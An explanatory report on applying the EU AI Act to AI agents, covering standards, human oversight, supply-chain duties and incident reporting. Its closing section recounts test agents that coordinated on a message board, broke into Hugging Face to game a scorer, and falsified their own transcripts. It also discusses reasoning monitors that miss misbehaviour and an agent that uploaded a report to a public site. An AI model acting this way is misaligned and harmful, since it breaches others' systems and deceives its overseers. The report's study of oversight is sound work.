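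It is hard to tell how many agents this conclusion rules out. It applies only to untraceable drift, but Nannini and colleagues also write that the methods needed to evaluate drift in systems of several agents have not yet been published. If so, the conclusion could rule out a large share of ambitious high-risk agents. Elsewhere they are more lenient and say that a provider need not solve every such problem before release if it has identified the problem, documented how it limits the effects and can detect when those limits fail, but this helps only where detection is possible.

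The conclusion also does not yet apply to systems like the housing agent, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules after Nannini and colleagues wrote. The amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of Annex III systems now have until December 2027 to make drift traceable.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act can work for agents if a provider works from a complete inventory of what the agent does and whom it affects. The provider checks what data each tool handles and which laws apply as a result. The inventory limits what the agent can do when software outside the model enforces it. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read messages but has no function for sending or deleting them. Similarly, if the housing agent's connection to the city's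 records has no function for signing a tenancy, the agent can't use it to sign one, however much its behaviour drifts.

This is a good answer for agents with a few narrow tools, but it is weaker when a permitted tool is broad, because an agent can then do harm without exceeding its permissions. The housing agent has to write to applicants, and an inventory that lists "sends letters" does not limit what the agent might promise them.

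### The missing technical standards

A company that assesses itself needs to know how much testing is enough. Under the AI Act, harmonised standards are supposed to define this. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the corresponding requirements.

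Most of these standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. They then missed an extended deadline, which was August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut they had adopted by then. If the consultation on a draft ends positively, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Companies get the text sooner, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

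CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. It covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, including how it selects its compliance methods and handles changes. The Commission listed the standard on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. A week later, Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, recorded that the other standards were still in development. The housing company could follow the finished standard closely and still not know how accurate or robust its agent needs to be.

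The standards closer to that question are at an earlier stage. The draft for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the cybersecurity draft both went out for consultation in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

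The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and it points companies to the Code of Practice instead. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code brings a presumption of conformity, but Marcelin holds that only harmonised standards can do this. If Marcelin is right, a model's developer can use the code as evidence of compliance but still has to persuade the regulator.

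Finished standards could specify how often to save an agent's memory or how to test a replacement model, but they could not determine which of two defensible housing lists is correct. Nannini and colleagues, who studied the January 2026 drafts, expected them to deal with excessive permissions and with agents that evade oversight, but found no coverage of agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while running. Unless later drafts add these subjects, providers will have to write their own specifications, and following those will not create a presumption that they comply with the Act.

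## Human oversight of systems that act on their own

Checks before release will miss some faults, so the EU AI Act also requires that people can watch a high-risk system at work and step in. An agent can act so fast that they have very little time to do so. The housing agent could rank 400 households and send every letter in the time a caseworker needs to open the first file.

### What providers and deployers must do

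Article 14 of the Act is a duty on the provider, and it concerns design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
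- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The article sets a procedure for only one use, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. For every other use, the provider chooses which measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer.

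The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a city that deploys the housing agent to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The city must also monitor the agent according to those instructions, and suspend it if it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

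Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. The provider's instructions might say that a caseworker should check every refusal before it goes out. They doubt that a general duty to follow instructions clearly obliges the city to set up a complex oversight procedure, and they read the monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation. The provider would then have to design for oversight that the city would not have to carry out, even though the city is much closer to the households.

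The city has less room under the text than this suggests. *Article 13* requires the instructions to include the oversight measures from Article 14, so a city that ignores those measures is not following the instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", wording that makes little sense if they need not implement the measures. Public bodies must also describe how they have implemented the measures when they assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. A city that skipped the caseworker's check altogether would probably be in breach.

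The rules are weaker on how well the city must carry out this oversight. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer, so a city could give one caseworker 3,000 letters a day and still claim to have followed the instructions. In practice, companies point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The EU also softened a related duty in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) only requires them to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on deployers' obligations in 2026, according to *Supporting the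 implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Approval, supervision and later review

A caseworker could approve each of the agent's actions, watch it work and interrupt when necessary, or examine its work afterwards. Article 14 allows all three, but the demands on the caseworker differ considerably.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | How fast they must act | If the action cannot be undone |
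|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | What this action will do and whether it fits the task | No fixed deadline, but the agent waits | They can still prevent it |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | What the agent is doing now and what it will probably do next | Before the harmful step finishes, sometimes within seconds | They can prevent it only if they see it coming |
| Review afterwards | What a correct result looks like and what evidence would expose a fault | Before anyone relies on the result | They can only limit the damage and prevent a repeat |

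People who work with agents combine these arrangements and add others. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers. Besides watching agents and reviewing their work, the developers set limits on what an agent could do before letting it start, and worked out the plan with it. The interviews describe what careful users do but don't measure how many mistakes they catch.

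### Stop buttons and rollbacks

An industrial saw is safe once it stops, but stopping an AI agent can leave a job half done. Suppose a caseworker stops the housing agent when it has sent 250 of its 400 letters. Some households know the result and others have heard nothing, and the agent may have reserved flats for people it has not yet told. To provide a halt "in a safe state", the provider has to work out beforehand where the agent can stop without leaving work unfinished in this way. The provider could make the agent finish the current batch first, but the stop button would take longer to work, and the agent might keep sending the letters that made the caseworker press it.

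Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill switch, which shuts a system down when certain events occur, works only if somebody can specify those events in advance. A trading firm can set its switch to trip at a given loss. The city could set one to stop its agent if it sends more than 500 letters in a day, but this would not catch an agent that stays under the limit and makes an unfounded promise in every letter.

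This objection is strongest against automatic switches. A caseworker can press a stop button for a reason nobody listed in advance, but only if they notice the problem and judge it serious enough to halt a service people depend on. Kolt notes that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause large losses, so an overseer who is only fairly sure something is wrong has good reason to hesitate.

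A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works only if a safe earlier state exists and returning to it undoes the harm. The city can restore yesterday's database, though it would lose whatever its caseworkers entered today. It can't recall a letter it has sent, and a family that gave up its old flat because of that letter may not get the flat back. Restoring the environment that Amazon's Kiro deleted could not give customers back the 13 hours of service they lost. Oversight of actions like these is useful only if it happens before the system acts.

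### What people do when they oversee agents

Much of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from Anthropic, which sells them. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 actions by agents running on its models, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action. New users switched this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

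Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that somebody was paying attention at that moment. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats supplying context as a benefit of human oversight, and it surely is one, but it reveals little about how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

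People were also less involved in the harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a human where there was none. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful, but it depends on the agent recognising when it needs help.

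A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), directly tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

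The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was making the automated check the default so that customers could leave agents running longer. I don't expect the 13.6% figure to hold exactly for caseworkers or accountants.

Data from real use show a similar pattern, however. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, and 62% of users have bypassed these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but it also gives users very little practice at refusing. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, and notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

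*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped, largely because participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. But people noticed dark patterns somewhat less often when supervising than when working alone, with 66% of responses reporting none, compared with 59%. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which appeared side by side, and often missing actions because the page changed so fast.

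Reviewing the work afterwards removes the time pressure, but it doesn't ensure that people check the right things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose code contained silent defects, which produce no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks while their confidence stayed about the same, so their confidence gave almost no indication of which work to check again.

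### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose the city runs ten agents across housing and other benefits. Each takes 120 actions an hour, and a proper review takes three minutes. The number of reviewers needed at any time is:

agents × actions per hour × share escalated to a person × minutes per review ÷ 60

| Share of actions escalated | Reviews per hour | Reviewers needed | Time per review with one reviewer |
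|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 60 | 3 seconds |
| 20% | 240 | 12 | 15 seconds |
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 1 minute |
| 0.8% | About 10 | About half of one person's time | The full 3 minutes |

The last row uses the share of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample. It makes selective approval look cheap, but nearly half of that sample came from software engineering, where people can undo most steps. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and writing to applicants is a large part of the housing agent's job. If one action in five is a letter, the city needs twelve reviewers for ten agents. That may still cost less than doing all the work by hand, but it removes much of the saving that led the city to buy the agents.

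Averages also understate the load, because cases arrive in bunches. With 19 escalations an hour, a single reviewer would be busy for 57 minutes of every hour. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, cases would wait an average of 57 minutes before the reviewer opened them. The city would have to hire a second person, leave the agents idle or accept faster reviews.

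### Keeping approval for irreversible or costly actions

People could approve only the few actions that are hard or impossible to undo and let the agent do the rest alone. Anthropic opposes laws that require human approval of every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even when its automated check is running.

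Spain's data protection authority has proposed that an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data, and takes autonomous action that affects individuals, according to Nannini and colleagues. The housing agent does all three, since it reads whatever applicants send, looks up their incomes, and writes to them with a decision. If it only drafted the letters and a caseworker sent them, it would no longer take the action on its own.

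Selective approval greatly reduces the number of reviews, but somebody still has to decide correctly which actions need one. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Uploading a file is routine, and only the destination made this upload dangerous. Harm can also build up through steps that each look reversible. Suppose the housing agent's notes gradually push large families down the ranking. No single note would seem to need approval, but by the time anyone notices the pattern, other households will be living in the flats.

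Giving reviewers fewer requests may not be enough, because fatigue is not the whole problem. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have done badly because almost every request they saw was harmless. A reviewer who sees only serious cases might look harder, but the experiment did not test this. Still, the result suggests that a city should not rely on a caseworker's approval as its only protection against an irreversible mistake.

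Reviewers' expertise also limits oversight. Kolt cites an argument by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that relying on people to monitor systems built to outperform them is somewhat circular. A caseworker can spot a letter addressed to the wrong family, but may have to redo much of the agent's work to judge whether the family deserved its place in the ranking, and three minutes is not enough for that.

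Human oversight may depend as much on what people are asked to approve as on how often they are asked. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting. Some of this difference must arise because plans are more often wrong or incomplete, or because users change their minds. Still, people can assess a plan against their own aims, which they often cannot do with a single command.

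The city could therefore have a caseworker approve the ranked list before any letters go out. An hour reviewing the list would replace 400 reviews of three minutes each, or 20 hours of work. The mailing software could then block any letter that does not match the approved list, so the agent could not depart from it. The caseworker would still need to be able to recognize a bad list, and have the time and authority to reject it.

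## Duties divided among model makers, agent builders and users

A caseworker's ability to recognise a bad list depends partly on information that other companies hold. The company that trained the model knows where it tends to fail, and the company that built the agent knows what its tests covered, but neither sees the city's applicants. The EU AI Act gives each company its own duties and requires some to share what they know.

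### One hiring agent and its suppliers

Suppose a software company sells a hiring agent to a retailer. According to Nannini and colleagues, such agents screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews, draft rejection emails and hold first interviews by chat. For these tasks, the agent connects to the retailer's applicant-tracking system (its database of job applications), a calendar, email and internal staff records. The software company did not train the language model inside the agent, and other companies supply most of the connections.

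EU law treats the model and the agent separately. The model's maker has the duties for general-purpose models, the agent's builder has those of a provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer that uses the agent has those of a deployer.

| Party | Main EU duties | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model for builders; also assess and reduce systemic risks if the model poses them | How it trained the model and how the model did in general tests | The model's behaviour, and when to update or withdraw it |
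| Agent builder | Manage risks, test and document the agent, design it for human oversight, assess its conformity | The agent's design, permissions and test results | Instructions, tools, default settings, usually the choice of model |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the agent, keep logs, tell workers and applicants about it | The vacancies, the applicants and any complaints | Selection criteria, local settings, whether to act on a ranking |
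| Suppliers of tools and data connections | Agree in writing what help they will give the builder, with an exception for free open-source tools | How their own software works and when it will change | What data the agent receives, and in what format |

Article 26 requires the retailer to make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. A public employer would also have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but an ordinary private retailer would not.

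This division assigns some duties to the party best able to perform them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's maker can stop it from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than dozens of builders adding their own filters. But the maker can't anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools. For example, it could test whether the model scores a CV differently when the applicant's name changes, but that test wouldn't show how the retailer's database labels a career break.

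A builder that retrains the model on past hiring decisions may also become a model provider. Its duties as a provider, such as documenting the new training data, would then cover only its own modification, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. It would still have all its duties for the agent.

Some products divide control more finely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses set up their own agents by filling in templates. The platform automatically selects an OpenAI model, which the customer can't inspect. The customer decides what the agent is for and whether its actions need approval, so HubSpot can't foresee every use.

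### When an employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A staffing agency might sell the hiring agent under its own brand.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The retailer might connect the agent to software that scores video interviews, which the builder's assessment did not cover.
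- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The retailer might use a general office agent to rank applicants.

The original builder then stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the copies it sells to everyone else. Osmond and Jego argue that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an openly available model, puts it in an agent loop and connects it to a live database. This seems an odd example, because a company that does all that has built a new AI system and is its provider if it puts the system into service under its own name. The rules are harder to apply to a retailer that has only typed a new instruction.

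That retailer would have to assess an agent whose design it has never seen. The Act already required, in general terms, that the original provider cooperate. The July 2026 amendment, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. For example, the builder might have to disclose that its agent misreads CVs laid out in two columns and let the retailer run trial applications through it, though the builder can still protect its trade secrets.

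None of this applies if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A fair argument for this exception is that a builder that has told its customers not to use an agent for recruitment should not have to open its files to a customer that ignores the warning. The retailer can instead buy an agent built for hiring.

But because of the exception, the new duty will seldom apply to general agents. The exclusions that keep such an agent out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines will often also release its builder from cooperating. Without those exclusions, the agent is probably high-risk from the start. In that case the builder is already the provider, and a retailer that uses the agent to rank applicants has not changed the agent's purpose.

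The duty should still help when somebody rebrands or modifies a high-risk system. It also covers a narrow product whose maker never mentioned high-risk uses, such as an email sorter that a manager uses to sort CVs. Regulators could read the exception more strictly, since "do not use this for recruitment" is not quite the same as "do not change this into a high-risk system". The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

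### Many hands and the suppliers of tools

Suppose the company behind the applicant-tracking system changes how it exports CVs, so that the end date of a person's current job is now blank instead of "present". The hiring agent takes the blank to mean that the person has left the job, and starts ranking employed applicants too low. The tracking company knows about the change but not that an AI agent reads the field. The agent's builder tested it on the old format, and the model's maker doesn't know the database exists. The retailer sees the rankings, but they look normal.

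Political theorists and computer ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that no single party has the knowledge, control and responsibility together. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Act takes account of the problem by dividing duties among roles. But they criticise the Act for relying on companies further down the chain to manage risks using assurances from those above them, which may arrive late or lack detail. They also cite American experience with ordinary software, where some suppliers passed risk management to users who had little practical control over the risks.

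A tool supplier is usually neither a model provider nor the provider of an AI system, so the Act's main duties do not apply to it. A calendar service, for example, does not have to test how agents use its calendar. This is reasonable in itself, because the service may have millions of customers and no way to know which are hiring.

The Act relies on contracts here. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that the article covers suppliers of inputs as well as the Act's main operators, but that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines. For the hiring agent,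 even a short agreement could have helped. If the tracking company had promised 30 days' notice of any change to its export format, the builder could have tested the new format before any applicant lost a place.

Contracts of this kind have several gaps:

- Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, although suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A builder that uses a free connector written by a volunteer has nobody who must sign an agreement.
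- The duty applies only if the agent is high-risk. The builder of an ordinary coding agent cannot use Article 25(4) to demand anything from its suppliers, even if the agent can delete a live database.
- The builder has to know who its suppliers are. An agent that finds a new tool while running may use it before the two companies have heard of each other.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. The provision that allows this mentions suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but the amendment did not add AI models to it. A small builder might therefore have no such terms to use when negotiating with a model maker, where it has the least bargaining power. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the terms would produce the necessary cooperation anyway, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body start by pooling the information that companies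 already have to report under the Act.

### What agent companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined how much companies publish about their agents. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 general-purpose products that were publicly available, could act with limited supervision, and were popular or came from a major developer. For each one, they looked for 45 items of information in documents, websites and demonstrations as of 31 December 2025, but they did not test the agents.

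Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). The share missing was 66% for business platforms, 60% for agents that operate a browser and 44% for chat products. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23.

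Companies disclosed more about their models than about the agents built on them. Only four products had a system card (a public report on a system's abilities and risks) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's website, under *Further Details*, counts 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those disclosed no safety evaluation of the agent. A retailer that reads only the model's report would learn little about what happens once the agent can reject somebody by email.

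A company may have run its tests without publishing information about them. The Act mostly requires providers to give documentation to their customers and to authorities, not to publish it, so a builder may get information from its model supplier that the researchers could not find. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The index also excludes products made for a single field, such as a specialist hiring agent. However, 11 of the 30 products advertise automation of business functions such as human resources. Many of these products will have changed since the end of 2025.

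The index also shows how builders hand duties to their customers. For 21 of the 30 agents, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI, and the business platforms generally leave this to the customer. For a hiring agent, that arrangement partly matches the Act, which requires the employer to inform applicants. The duty to stop an agent is harder to delegate, because an employer can use only the controls the builder provides. Four agents that run on their own, including HubSpot's, had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

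### When two companies' agents interact

Now suppose the hiring agent asks another company's agent, which checks employment histories, to confirm that an applicant worked at a certain firm from 2019 to 2022. The checking agent's records cover only one country and the applicant worked in another, so it replies "no record found". The hiring agent treats the reply as evidence of a false CV and rejects the applicant.

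Neither agent malfunctioned in any obvious way. The checking company can see that its agent gave an accurate answer, but not what the hiring agent did with it. The builder and the retailer can see that the applicant was rejected after a failed check, but they can't tell how narrow the search was. Somebody has to compare the two records to find the mistake, and the applicant has access to neither.

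Anita Srinivasan, then a master's student in law, argued in June 2026 on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that rules written for a single agent do not settle cases in which one agent chooses another while running. These rules assume that a person authorised a particular system to act and that its developer can be identified. In such cases, no person has chosen the combination of agents, and a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that it caused the harm autonomously. When agents from three companies act in a chain, the statute does not specify which company loses this defence.

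Much of Srinivasan's argument concerns who pays damages, but the same difficulty affects regulatory duties. The retailer must suspend the agent if it has reason to think the agent is endangering people's rights, but it has no such reason while every record it can see looks normal. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a standard way to identify agents and a record of each handoff between them, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Under the proposal, legislators would also set a default rule for dividing liability, such as presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless that developer shows otherwise.

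Companies can divide these duties by contract, as they do with other suppliers, and some already do for simpler arrangements. Unless' *EU AI Act compliance* describes a standard contract appendix that names the software company as the provider and sets out its duties and its customers'. The builder of the hiring agent could similarly require the checking company to state which countries each search covered and to keep its records for a year. If the checking agent is part of the high-risk system, Article 25(4) already requires a written agreement between the two companies.

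Dividing duties by contract works well when a builder picks its partners in advance, and a marketplace for agents could extend this by making every company accept the same terms on joining. However, Article 25 expressly allows a contract to reallocate the provider's duties only when a company puts its own name on a system. It has no such wording for a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose, so a retailer that does either probably remains the provider whatever its contract says. The rejected applicant also usually can't enforce the contract, because they are not a party to it.

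Srinivasan's argument is strongest for agents that choose their partners while running, because contracts help least there. If the two companies have never dealt with each other, they have no contract, and a default rule has to fill the gap. A presumption against the coordinating agent's developer would also give that developer a good reason to let its agent delegate only to companies that have already signed one.

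## Logs, monitoring and incident reports

A presumption about which company is responsible helps only if someone can establish from records what the agents did. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep such records for high-risk systems, and both the Act and the American state laws require companies to report the worst events to a public body. But when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the California office that receives these reports concluded that the law did not require a report.

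### From the log to the regulator

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people recognise when the system has become risky or has been substantially modified. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists specific items to record, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. For other systems, the provider decides what to record.

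For a credit-scoring model, it may be enough to log the applicant's data, the score and the model version. The housing agent needs a much fuller log that also covers the steps between the application and the final letter. If a family complains about its place in the ranking, the city has to know which registers the agent searched, what they returned, which stored notes it read and whether a caseworker approved the list.

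Six months may also be too short. A family refused in January might learn in August that the agent had been pushing large families down the list. By then the city could have deleted January's logs, unless another law required it to keep them. But keeping logs indefinitely would put applicants' privacy at risk, because the logs contain their incomes and addresses.

Article 72 adds post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This suits agents better than a single check before release, since gradual drift in a ranking is the kind of fault it should find. But the provider reviews its own data. An authority can request the logs, but nobody sends them to it routinely, so it usually depends on this sequence:

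1. The system records what it did.
2. A person or a monitoring program notices something unusual.
3. Somebody at the company decides that the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.
4. The company reports it before the deadline.
5. The authority reviews the report and decides whether to act.

Article 73 governs the last three steps for high-risk systems. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident to tell the national authority, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures,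 which can include ordering a recall.

Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule complicates repairs to an agent with a memory. If the housing company restores the agent's notes from April to stop the harm, it may erase the evidence of what went wrong, so it should save a copy of the current notes first.

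### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It was mainly testing an internal model that it had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment.

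Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

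They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed that it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have passed with the answers they already had from cheating.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

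| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
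| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The companies compared records and found the connection |
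| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI therefore had useful records more than six weeks before the break-in. The June alert worked, and the responders found the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the responders' decision to let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

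OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because by August OpenAI had studied the incident and knew what to look for. The method may also become less useful because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

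OpenAI now requires this monitoring for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as one of these, responders would have had to justify continuing the test.

The agents also tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. The falsification they saw was small in scale, but it shows why companies need a log that the agent cannot access. Even a sound log may not show which model was responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*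 (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not see the connection either until it contacted Hugging Face about the exposed credentials.

Reading such logs takes a lot of work. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small company with one compliance officer would struggle to review even a fraction of that many transcripts.

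OpenAI limited the investigators' inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. It could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had no mandate to ask why nobody acted on the warnings in May, so the public evidence on that question comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Why California did not require a report

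On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

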